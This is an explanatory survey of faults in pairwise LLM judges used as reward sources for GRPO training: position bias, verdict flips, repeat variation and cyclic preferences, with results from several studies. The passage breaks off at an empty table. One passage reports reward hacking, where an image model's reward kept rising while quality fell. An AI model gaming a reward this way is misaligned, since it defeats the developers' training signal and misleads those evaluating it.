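# Position bias, intransitivity and inconsistent verdicts in pairwise LLM reward judges

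## What is a pairwise judge, and how do its verdicts become rewards?

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use these judges to compare finished models and to supply rewards when training another model by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model produces answers, an external source gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. For a math problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the result and supply the reward. Essays, travel plans and research reports have no such checker, so developers use a judge instead.

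Pairwise judges have well-known faults. They tend to favour the answer in a particular position, they sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and their preferences can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These faults carry over into the training signal, which is made up of the judge's verdicts.

A pairwise judge receives a query and two responses and returns a label, A or B, as formalized in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Many judges write their reasoning first. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained some judges to return only the label and others to return a strength of preference between −3 and 3. A pointwise judge evaluates one answer at a time. The kind that *IRPM* (2026) describes reads a prompt and an answer, writes a critique and then gives a score. An older kind of reward model outputs only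 a score.

### From a group of answers to a training update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt from the model under training. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, credits the method to the DeepSeekMath paper of Shao and colleagues (2024). Earlier algorithms trained an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and measures each rollout against the rest of its group. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

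$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. A positive advantage makes training raise the probability of the tokens in that rollout, a negative one makes it lower them, and the size of the advantage sets how hard it pushes. When the reward judges only the finished answer, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain, it arrives once, at the last token. So one number has to stand for the whole answer.

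Four rollouts with rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, so their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 give exactly the same advantages. The calculation removes both the level of the rewards and the overall size of the gaps, leaving only where each rollout stands relative to its peers, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also stresses.

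A reader who knows how neural networks learn may expect trouble at this point. Ordinary training sends an error signal backwards through every component, and a judge that prints the letter A offers no slope to follow. GRPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which do not need one. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the sum over all possible answers $y$ of the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that the model gives that answer to prompt $x$, times its reward $r(y)$. The model's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probability. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is

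$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\right]$$

Policy-gradient training differentiates only the log-probability, which the model being trained computes itself, and multiplies the result by the reward. GRPO multiplies by the advantage instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly includes preference models and non-differentiable checking rules among the usable sources of reward. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), the reward need not be continuous either. A closed model behind a paid API can therefore serve as a judge, even if it returns only one letter per call. The gradient estimate has higher variance, however, because it uses only the reward's value, not its slope.

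### Getting one number per rollout out of comparisons

GRPO needs a number for each rollout, and a pairwise judge delivers a verdict for each pair. The most direct conversion is to count wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, had a judge compare the rollouts in a group with one another and gave each rollout its win rate as reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

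The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the judge prefers rollout $i$ to rollout $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight rollouts, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Eight rollouts make 28 pairs. The *Pref-GRPO* text describes ordered pairs, which would mean 56 calls, but its reported request counts suggest 28. Each training step took 112 pairwise requests, compared with 32 for pointwise scoring with the same group size. Since 32 pointwise requests cover four groups of eight, the pairwise judge made 112 / 4 = 28 comparisons per group. It apparently saw each pair in only one order, so the win rate does not cancel out any preference for one of the two positions. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tournament method for training agents, judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls to 56 when every rollout meets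 every other.

The extra calls took less time than their number suggests because the server ran them in parallel. With eight rollouts, the reward step took 7 seconds for pairwise judging and 3 seconds for pointwise scoring. With sixteen rollouts, pairwise judging made 480 requests and took 22 seconds, while pointwise scoring made 64 requests and took 5 seconds. *Pref-GRPO* trains an image generator. Training on text would require the same number of calls, but the timings may differ, especially when a judge has to read two long answers and reason about them before deciding.

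Another conversion needs fewer judge calls and uses the judge's confidence as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual practice, which the paper's own ranking-based method replaces. The model under training first writes a reference answer by always taking the most probable next token. The judge then compares each rollout with that reference. The reward is the probability, between 0 and 1, the judge assigns to the token naming the rollout as the better answer. Eight rollouts require eight judge calls and one extra generated answer.

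The graded value tends to disappear when the judge reasons before answering. The probability of the verdict token is then often close to 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict, so a narrow win looks much like an easy one. Some developers therefore turn the reasoning off, but this gives up one of the main attractions of using a language model as a judge.

*Think-RM* avoids computing a reward for each rollout at all. The judge evaluates each pair once, again 28 calls for a group of eight (its own training runs used groups of four, which need six). Hong and colleagues record the result as $d_{ij}$, positive if rollout $i$ won, and set $d_{ji} = -d_{ij}$. With the graded judge, $d_{ij}$ is the strength of preference. With the judge that returns only a label, it is plus or minus one divided by the length of the judge's reasoning, on the theory that a long deliberation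 signals a close call. A verdict after 2,000 tokens of reasoning thus counts a fifth as much as one after 400. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)} \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

The derivation starts from GRPO's formula. Suppose every $d_{ij}$ were the difference $r_i - r_j$ between two hidden scores. Then the sum of $d_{ij}$ over $j$, divided by $G$, would equal $r_i$ minus the group mean, and the sum of squares would give the standard deviation. The pairwise formula would therefore give GRPO's advantage without computing the individual scores.

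That supposition is strong because differences between hidden scores add up along a chain, so $d_{12} + d_{23}$ must equal $d_{13}$. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce its verdicts. The formula still produces advantages, but they don't correspond to any scoring of the answers.

*Think-RM* also scales advantages differently from GRPO with win rates. If all verdicts had the same strength, its divisor would depend only on the size of the group, so rollouts whose wins and losses nearly cancel would get advantages near zero. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the win rates, which scales the same small differences up to a standard deviation of one.

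| Source of the number | What the judge reads | Calls for 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | each rollout alone | 8 |
| Probability of the verdict token | each rollout beside one reference answer | 8 |
| Win rate, one order | every pair once | 28 |
| Win rate, both orders | every pair twice | 56 |
| Pairwise strengths (*Think-RM*) | every pair once | 28 |

### Why developers pay for the extra calls

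Pointwise scoring takes less compute than pairwise judging, but it becomes less useful for GRPO as a model improves. The model's answers to a given prompt grow more alike, and a pointwise judge gives them nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues report scores squeezed into roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When they had the judge score the same rollouts repeatedly for one example query, the scores varied about as much between repeats as between different rollouts. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so a small spread magnifies this noise. Suppose four equally good answers receive 0.851, 0.850, 0.850 and 0.849. The top one gets an advantage of 1.41 and the bottom one −1.41, so the model is trained to favor one over the other because of noise.

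*Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage and links it to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while real quality falls. In its run with HPSv2, a pointwise image scorer, scores kept rising after about step 160 while the images became over-saturated.

Comparisons should help because it is often easier to say which of two similar things is better than to give each a calibrated score. But win counts can still reflect luck. If a judge tossed a coin for every pair among eight equally good answers, some would still win more often than others, and GRPO would still scale those differences up to full-sized advantages. The case for making 28 calls instead of eight depends on the judge being more accurate when it compares close answers than when it scores them.

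In a control experiment in *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues kept the same pointwise judge, UnifiedReward, but converted its scores into win rates by comparing them. On UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how faithfully images follow their prompts, training on the raw scores reached 63.62, on the converted win rates 64.32, and on real pairwise verdicts 69.46. The conversion therefore accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained. The rest came with the pairwise judge, a different model that reasons before it decides, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain is due to comparing and how much to a better judge. The conversion did reduce a drift towards unnaturally dark images, which gives some support to the paper's conclusion that the relative form of the reward is the key stabilising factor.

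For text, Hong and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. With the benchmark's correction for answer length, training on pairwise verdicts gave win rates between 31.6% and 31.9%, compared with 27.5% for training with a conventional scalar reward model and 24.5% for the starting model. Without the correction, the best pairwise result was 47.2% against 33.1%, but that model also wrote answers about a quarter longer. Here too, the two arms differ in the type of judge as well as the type of reward. Pairwise rewards look worthwhile in both papers, but neither fully isolates the reason.

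### The faults and how to measure them

Four faults recur in work on pairwise judges, and it is easy to take one for another.

Position bias is a judge's systematic tendency to favour answers in one position, whatever their quality. For example, a judge leans towards the first position if it picks the first answer in 70 of 100 pairs when the better answer comes first in only 50.

A verdict flip is a change in which of two answers the judge prefers when only their order changes. For example, the judge may prefer A when it reads A first, but prefer B when it reads B first.

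Repeat variation can occur without swapping the order of the responses. For example, a judge might receive exactly the same input three times and answer A, A, B. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and according to Wang and colleagues' account of RRC, verdicts vary especially when the judge reasons first.

A judge's preferences are intransitive if they contain a cycle, which involves at least three answers. For example, a judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter.

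A judge can have some of these faults without others, as two imaginary judges show. The first tosses a fair coin on every call. It has no position bias, yet on half of all pairs it chooses a different answer when the order is swapped. The second always picks the answer in the first position. It never varies on a repeated input, but swapping the order changes its choice on every pair. If the developer numbers the rollouts and always puts the lower number first, this judge's verdicts form a ranking with no cycles, but the ranking is worthless because it only reproduces the numbering. The judge in the cycle example could give each verdict reliably in both orders and still be intransitive.

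The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes after a swap. It does not separate position bias from repeat variation, so careful researchers also repeat the unswapped input and check whether the flips favour one position. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs with a known correct answer on which the judge is right in both orders. Suppose that out of 100 such pairs a judge is right in both orders on 70, wrong in both on 10 and flips on 20. Its flip rate is 20% and its position-consistent accuracy is 70%. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 80%, because the judge is right in one of the two orders on each flipped pair. The coin-tossing judge scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on position-consistent accuracy.

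The percentage of non-transitive triples is the share of all sets of three answers whose verdicts form a cycle. Eight rollouts contain 56 such sets. If every comparison has a winner, at most 20 of them (about 36%) can be cyclic, and the coin-tossing judge would average 14 (25%). If a judge can also declare ties, other patterns break transitivity too (A ties with B, B ties with C, yet A beats C), so its percentage is not comparable with those of judges that must pick a winner.

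## How often does the order of two answers change the verdict, and why?

How often swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict depends on the judge and the answers. In the studies below that report a figure, the share of pairs whose verdict changes ranges from about one in six to three in four.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, math and coding. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer on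 30.0% of the pairs and the second on 5.0%. For Claude-v1, the figures were 75.0% and zero.

When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining inconsistent verdicts more often favoured the second answer. Much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the label "Assistant A". GPT-4's consistency hardly changed. An ordinary swap test can't distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for the position, because most prompts label the first answer A.

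These judges are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it compares two samples from one model, like those in a GRPO group. Most later studies compare answers from different models.

### Newer judges lean in different directions

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave three newer judges, GPT-4o-mini (2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026), the same pairs of summaries in both orders. Each judge read the source text and both summaries, then returned a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie, without reasoning beforehand. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero. The table shows the number of pairs whose verdict depended on the order.

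| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First position both times | Second position both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first summary in both orders on only one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer verdicts that depended on order, and those verdicts favored one position much less strongly.

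To put a number on the lean, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which each pair has a quality gap $\theta$ and each judge has a constant position bias $\beta$. The log-odds that the judge picks summary A over summary B are

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

where $AB$ means that A came first and $BA$ that it came second. The quality gap keeps its sign when the summaries swap places and the bias reverses, so with both orders one can solve for each: $\theta = (\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA})/4$ and $\beta = (\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA})/4$. With one order, only the sum $\theta + \beta$ is visible, and a good answer in a bad position looks the same as a mediocre answer in a good one.

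The estimates of $\beta$ were about −2.35 for Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the range of uncertainty for the last estimate included zero. A negative value means a lean towards the second position. If two summaries are equally good and the judge doesn't call a tie, these values imply that Haiku 4.5 picks the first one about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45%. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini therefore lean the opposite way from the judges of 2023.

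How much the order matters also depends on the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran several pairwise reward models on benchmarks where the better answer is known, using the dataset's fixed order, the reverse of that order and a random order for each pair. On PPE-IFEval, a test of judging how well answers follow instructions, RRM-7B, a model that reasons before it names a winner, scored 29.6% in one fixed order, 75.8% in the other and 51.0% with random order. On the chat part of RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, its scores in the two fixed orders differed much less, at 73.9% and 82.1%.

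These accuracies only put bounds on the flip rate. To go from 29.6% to 75.8%, RRM-7B must have changed its choice on at least 46.2% of the pairs. The true figure could be as high as 94.6%, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the total. For the same reason, equal accuracies don't show that a judge is consistent. A version of RM-R1-7B, another reasoning reward model, scored 53.8% and 54.1% in the two orders on IFBench, another instruction-following test. It could have changed its choice on hardly any pairs or on most of them.

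The preferred position can also change with the task. RRM-7B did better in the reversed order on FollowBench, InfoBench and IFBench. A second version of RM-R1-7B did better in the original order on the first two, by 8.4 and 9.9 points, but in the reversed order on IFBench, by 7.4 points. Unless chance explains some of the gaps, at least one of the two models must favour different positions on different benchmarks, wherever the better answers were placed in each dataset.

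Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers when they trained their own judge, Rubric-ARM. Its score on any benchmark varied by at most 1.8 points across the three arrangements.

### Order effects and repeat variation

A flip after a single swap can come from the new order or simply from running the judge again.

Suppose the judge picks answer A with probability $p_1$ when A comes first and $p_2$ when A comes second, and ignore ties. The chance that one call in each order gives different winners is

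$$F = p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

A flip rate measured with one swap per pair doesn't distinguish the effect of order from random variation. A judge that picks A 90% of the time in either order has a flip rate of 18%, even though order has no effect on it. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a repeated input could have the same flip rate if changing the order reverses its choice on 18 of every 100 pairs.

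Repeating each order separates them. The chance that two calls in the same order disagree is $2p(1-p)$. Write $R$ for the average of that quantity over the two orders, and

$$F - R = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

So the part of the flip rate due to order is the flip rate minus how often verdicts differ when the same order is repeated. This is 18% minus 18%, or 0%, for the first judge and 18% minus 0%, or 18%, for the second.

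Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open-weight judges: three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and one Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. Each judge always chose the most probable next token. Judging 100 pairs a second time in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 47 verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 judge, 19 for the 4-billion-parameter one, 30 for the largest and 43 for Llama. Since the repeats never varied, all of these changes came from the order.

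Judges that run on a provider's servers are less consistent when the same call is repeated. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the judge's version, set the temperature to zero and sent identical inputs ten times through Google's cloud platform. In the pilot runs, two calls on the same input disagreed 6.2% to 7.6% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 2.9% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The order of the answers stayed fixed within each run, so it did not cause these disagreements. Over the full benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, among other features of cloud serving, but did not isolate the cause.

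In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 29 pairs of answers to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each, and found a higher mean flip rate of 13.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with Ayyagari's. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial and used a temperature of 1, which adds randomness to every verdict, so the 13.6% mixes order effects with variation between repeated trials. Yagubyan also chose pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

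The two authors also define the flip rate differently. Yagubyan counts the share of trials outside the majority verdict, and Ayyagari counts the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs favor A eight times and B twice, the first measure is 20% and the second is 36%, because 16 of the 45 pairs of runs contain one A and one B. Yagubyan's figure would be even higher on Ayyagari's measure.

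Yagubyan's rates fell at temperature zero, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. He attributes the remainder to variation on the provider's side. If the answer order was still random in those trials, position bias could equally explain some of it.

Yagubyan also reports a bias towards the first position in GPT-4o-mini, for which "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. This is weak evidence because one table defines A as the answer shown first, but elsewhere A is the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. He acknowledges that the judge may instead have favoured its own family's answers.

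Ayyagari also swapped the answers, for one pair of models over 80 prompts. The same model won overall in both orders, and the variation between repeats was similar. He concludes that this rules out position bias for the pair, but the test doesn't support that conclusion. Individual verdicts could have changed with the order even though the variation between repeats was similar. One model was a lighter version of the other, so the unchanged overall winner shows only that position didn't outweigh a clear difference in quality. He cautions that more closely matched pairs might still show an effect.

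Haiku 4.5 appears in both this study and *BayesJudge*. It was the most repeatable judge on Ayyagari's benchmarks, but had by far the strongest position bias on the summaries. Low variation across repeated runs is no evidence that a judge ignores order, because a judge that strongly favours one position will give the same verdict whenever the same input is repeated. In Ayyagari's full runs, the reference answer always came first and the answer under test always came second, so a bias towards the second position could have made Haiku's verdicts more stable.

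Repeating a question with the answers in the same order therefore helps with repeat variation but not with position bias. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and a vote of 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. On the questions with the most unstable verdicts, it took 15 trials to match the majority 90% of the time. A group of eight rollouts has 28 pairs, so 11 trials per pair would take 308 judge calls.

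### Why close answers flip more

*BayesJudge* models the verdict as depending on the sum of the quality gap between two answers and the position bias. A large gap outweighs the bias, so the better answer wins in either position. Flips should be more common among answers of similar quality, because the bias can outweigh a small gap.

The same position bias flips more verdicts when the two answers are closer in quality. If we leave out ties and treat the two verdicts as independent draws, GPT-4o-mini's estimated bias of −0.57 gives a predicted flip rate of about 6% when an unbiased judge would pick the better answer 98% of the time, and 31% when it would do so 88% of the time. For two equally good answers, the predicted rate is 63%, higher than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

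Haiku 4.5 has a stronger position bias. It would be indifferent between two answers only if the one shown first were so much better that an unbiased judge would pick it 99% of the time.

This prediction comes from a fitted model that assumes a constant bias for each judge, and the reversals across benchmarks make that assumption doubtful. But the measurements mostly agree with it. RRM-7B's largest swings came on PPE-IFEval and IFBench, where its accuracy averaged over the two orders was 52.7% and 52.2%, close to guessing. On the four benchmarks where it averaged between 59% and 78%, the two orders differed by 8 to 12 points. A judge seems to rely on position when it can't identify the better answer, but not always, since the RM-R1 version with 53.8% and 54.1% on IFBench was about as close to guessing and had no visible lean.

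The four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark built for testing judges, and on 17.2% to 37.9% of pairs from MT-Bench. All four flipped more on JudgeBench, where they also had trouble finding the right answer, as their accuracy below shows. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the quality gap between answers.

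Repeat variation follows a similar pattern. Most of Ayyagari's items gave the same verdict every time, and the instability came from a minority where repeated calls disagreed about a third of the time or more. Haiku's rate of repeat variation was 2.9% when it compared two related Gemini models and 0.13% when it compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4. The output format also changed between those two runs, so the closeness of the answers may not explain all of the difference.

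A training group is close to the worst case because its answers come from one model and are similar. The older MT-Bench test used such pairs, and even GPT-4 was inconsistent on 35% of them. Zheng and colleagues warn that the answers were sometimes indistinguishable even to humans. This makes the test harsh for evaluation, where benchmarks usually compare different models, but such pairs are normal in reward computation. Flip rates from ordinary benchmarks therefore probably understate how often verdicts flip within a group.

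### How order gets into the computation

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from training data or from the left-to-right design of language models, but left the question open. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced how the order of the answers can affect a model's calculation.

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Most of the operations in a layer work on one token at a time and give the same result wherever the token stands. The exception is attention, the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens. Token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, which represents what it is looking for, and every token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which represents what it offers. The weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$ is

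$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \quad j \le i$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Order matters here in two places.

One source of order dependence is the causal mask, the condition $j \le i$, which lets a token use only itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first answer without access to the second, then processes the second with access to the first. Swapping the answers reverses these roles and changes the vectors for every token in both.

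The other is position encoding. Without it, the match between a query and a key would not depend on the tokens' positions. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position, so the match depends on the distance between the two tokens. Attention weights tend to shrink as that distance grows, and the second answer is closer than the first to the verdict the judge is writing.

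Wang and colleagues propose that the two mechanisms have opposing effects, with the causal mask favouring content further back and RoPE favouring content nearby. They gave Llama-3-8B twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document around. They then repeated the test with attention between the documents switched off. The change in accuracy at each position suggested the two opposing effects, but this is indirect support for a hypothesis about judges because the model was answering questions rather than comparing answers.

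If the analysis is right, the position a judge favours depends on which of the two opposing effects is stronger, and training can change that. The RewardBench results in the same paper are consistent with this. Among the Qwen-1.5 models, which are now at least two years old, the one with 4 billion parameters scored 29.5% when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The one with 110 billion scored 87.2% and 75.7%. Both models read from left to right, but the smaller one favoured the second answer and the larger one favoured the first. The analysis explains why order can affect a verdict, but it doesn't predict which position a given judge will favour.

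### A judge that cannot see the order

From this analysis Wang and colleagues built PINE (position-invariant inference), which changes how an existing model processes two answers, without any retraining.

First, PINE removes the causal mask between the two answers, so each can attend to the other. It keeps the mask within each answer because the model would otherwise lose information about word order.

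PINE then reassigns the positions. While the model processes the tokens of one answer, PINE treats that answer as the later one and the other as the earlier one, so both get the same treatment. For the tokens that follow, including the verdict, PINE orders the two answers by importance and puts the more important one nearer to the current token. To measure importance, it computes how strongly the current token attends to each answer without position encoding, then divides by the answer's length. In pilot experiments, leaving out the division by length replaced the position bias with a length bias.

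None of these steps uses the order of the answers. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order, neither do the vectors leaving it. The vectors entering the first layer encode only the tokens, so the order doesn't affect any later layer or the verdict. Wang and colleagues prove this for models with both changes in every layer.

An easier way to remove the order is to stop the answers from attending to each other and give them the same positions, as an earlier method, Parallel Context Windows, does. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 61.7% on RewardBench, compared with 66.7% for PINE and 64.8% for the unmodified model with shuffled answers. Letting the answers attend to each other apparently helps the model compare them.

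PINE's accuracy gains are harder to judge than its consistency. Most models reportedly improve by 8 to 10 points on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Llama-3-70B, for example, went from 78.9% with shuffled answers to 87.6% with PINE. But the unmodified model scored 87.8% when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. Its score with random order should be near the average of those two, about 84%, yet the reported 78.9% is lower than either. Measured against the average, PINE gains less than 4 points. For the Qwen-1.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the same comparison reduces the gain from 9.9 points to less than one. On the whole of RewardBench, Llama-3-70B's score with PINE (77.4%) is almost exactly the average of its scores in the two fixed orders. Some models improve by more. Qwen-2.5 with 72 billion parameters reached 91.3% on the reasoning part with PINE, compared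 with an average of about 85% for the two fixed orders.

PINE reliably removes the dependence on order and sometimes also makes the judge more accurate. For two answers it took about twice as long as ordinary judging, roughly the same as judging the pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code and expect to speed it up. On the two models for which they also averaged over both orders, PINE was 0.2 and 0.8 points better than averaging on the full benchmark and 4.4 and 4.8 points better on the reasoning part.

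PINE changes the model's internal attention computation, so developers can't use it with a closed model behind an API. The published tests cover only older models (Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5). PINE's guarantee covers only the order of the answers, so a judge that samples its words at random can still change its verdict on a repeated input, and nothing in the method prevents cycles.

### Predicting a flip from one verdict

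If swapping the two answers doesn't change the verdict, the second call only confirms the first. Shaik and colleagues asked whether the judge's internal state during the first call indicates that the verdict is likely to change after a swap.

Their judges wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a one-letter verdict. The researchers recorded the judge's activations, the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next, just before the verdict. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a probability. They used the second call, with the answers swapped, only to check whether the order changed which answer won.

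They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipping pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on features observable without activations: the judge's stated confidence, how strongly it favoured one verdict token over the other, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer it chose.

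| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | AUROC, activations | AUROC, other features | Flip rate, MT-Bench | AUROC, activations, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 37.9% | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 17.2% | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 17.3% | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 19.2% | 0.734 |

The activations did better for all four judges. The MT-Bench figures come from probes trained only on JudgeBench, so the signal carries over to different questions and answers.

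Shaik and colleagues also tested whether the probe only detects which answer the judge is about to choose. That choice alone helps predict flips, because if a judge leans towards the first position, its verdicts for the first answer are more likely to flip than its verdicts for the second. They therefore compared flipping and stable pairs on which the judge had made the same choice. The probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.785, but that of the other features fell further, to 0.660, so the activations contain information beyond the choice itself.

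In some cases, the judge's own token preference was a poor predictor of whether its verdict would survive a swap in answer order. For Llama, token preference alone reached an AUROC of only 0.518, hardly better than guessing. This matters for reward schemes that treat the probability of the verdict token as a measure of how clearly one answer won.

Verdicts on flipping pairs were also much less accurate. In the original order, the judges agreed with JudgeBench's reference verdict on 60% to 69% of stable pairs and 47% to 51% of flipping pairs. Accuracy on flipping pairs is always 50% when averaged over both orders, because one of the two verdicts must be right, so the useful finding is that stable verdicts were more accurate, though still far from reliable. Qwen3-4B, the steadiest judge on this benchmark, gave stable verdicts on 68.5% of pairs. At 60% to 69% accuracy on those pairs, it was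 right in both orders for between 41% and 47% of all pairs.

In principle, a developer could use the probe to decide which pairs need a second call. Shaik and colleagues did not test this or measure how many calls it would save, and the probe needs activations, which providers of closed models don't share. The evidence also comes from only four small judges. Among the Qwen3 models, the probe worked better on the larger ones, but its AUROC on JudgeBench was lowest for the Llama judge, which is about the size of the largest Qwen3 model. A developer would still have to run a new judge on a sample of pairs in both orders to find out whether the probe works on it.

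## How often are a judge's preferences cyclic?

Published studies find cyclic preferences in under 1% to about 15% of triples (sets of three answers) when every comparison must have a winner. When two answers can tie, the rate exceeds 20% for weak judges. Part of this variation comes from the judge and how similar the answers are. Much of the rest comes from how researchers treat ties and the order in which the judge reads the answers.

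### Closer answers, more violations

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. Both judges date from 2023, so the rates they found are out of date.

The researchers used answers from four sets of three models. In one set, each model was clearly better than the next. In another, all three were about equally good, with AlpacaEval win rates of 26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%. The other two sets fell in between. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the same answer winning. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

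Their main measure is the percentage of non-transitive triples. It is a blunt one. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a probability of 0.49 that A beats C counts as a violation just as a probability of zero does. They therefore added a softer measure. If the verdicts came from hidden quality scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds would add up along a chain:

$$\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

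A judge that prefers A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.8 should prefer A to C with probability 0.94. A measured probability of 0.55 would still count as transitive on the main measure, even though it is far below 0.94. The softer measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each of the three measured probabilities and the value predicted from the other two. The divergence is zero when the measured and predicted values match.

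| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-4-Turbo, soft measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, soft measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
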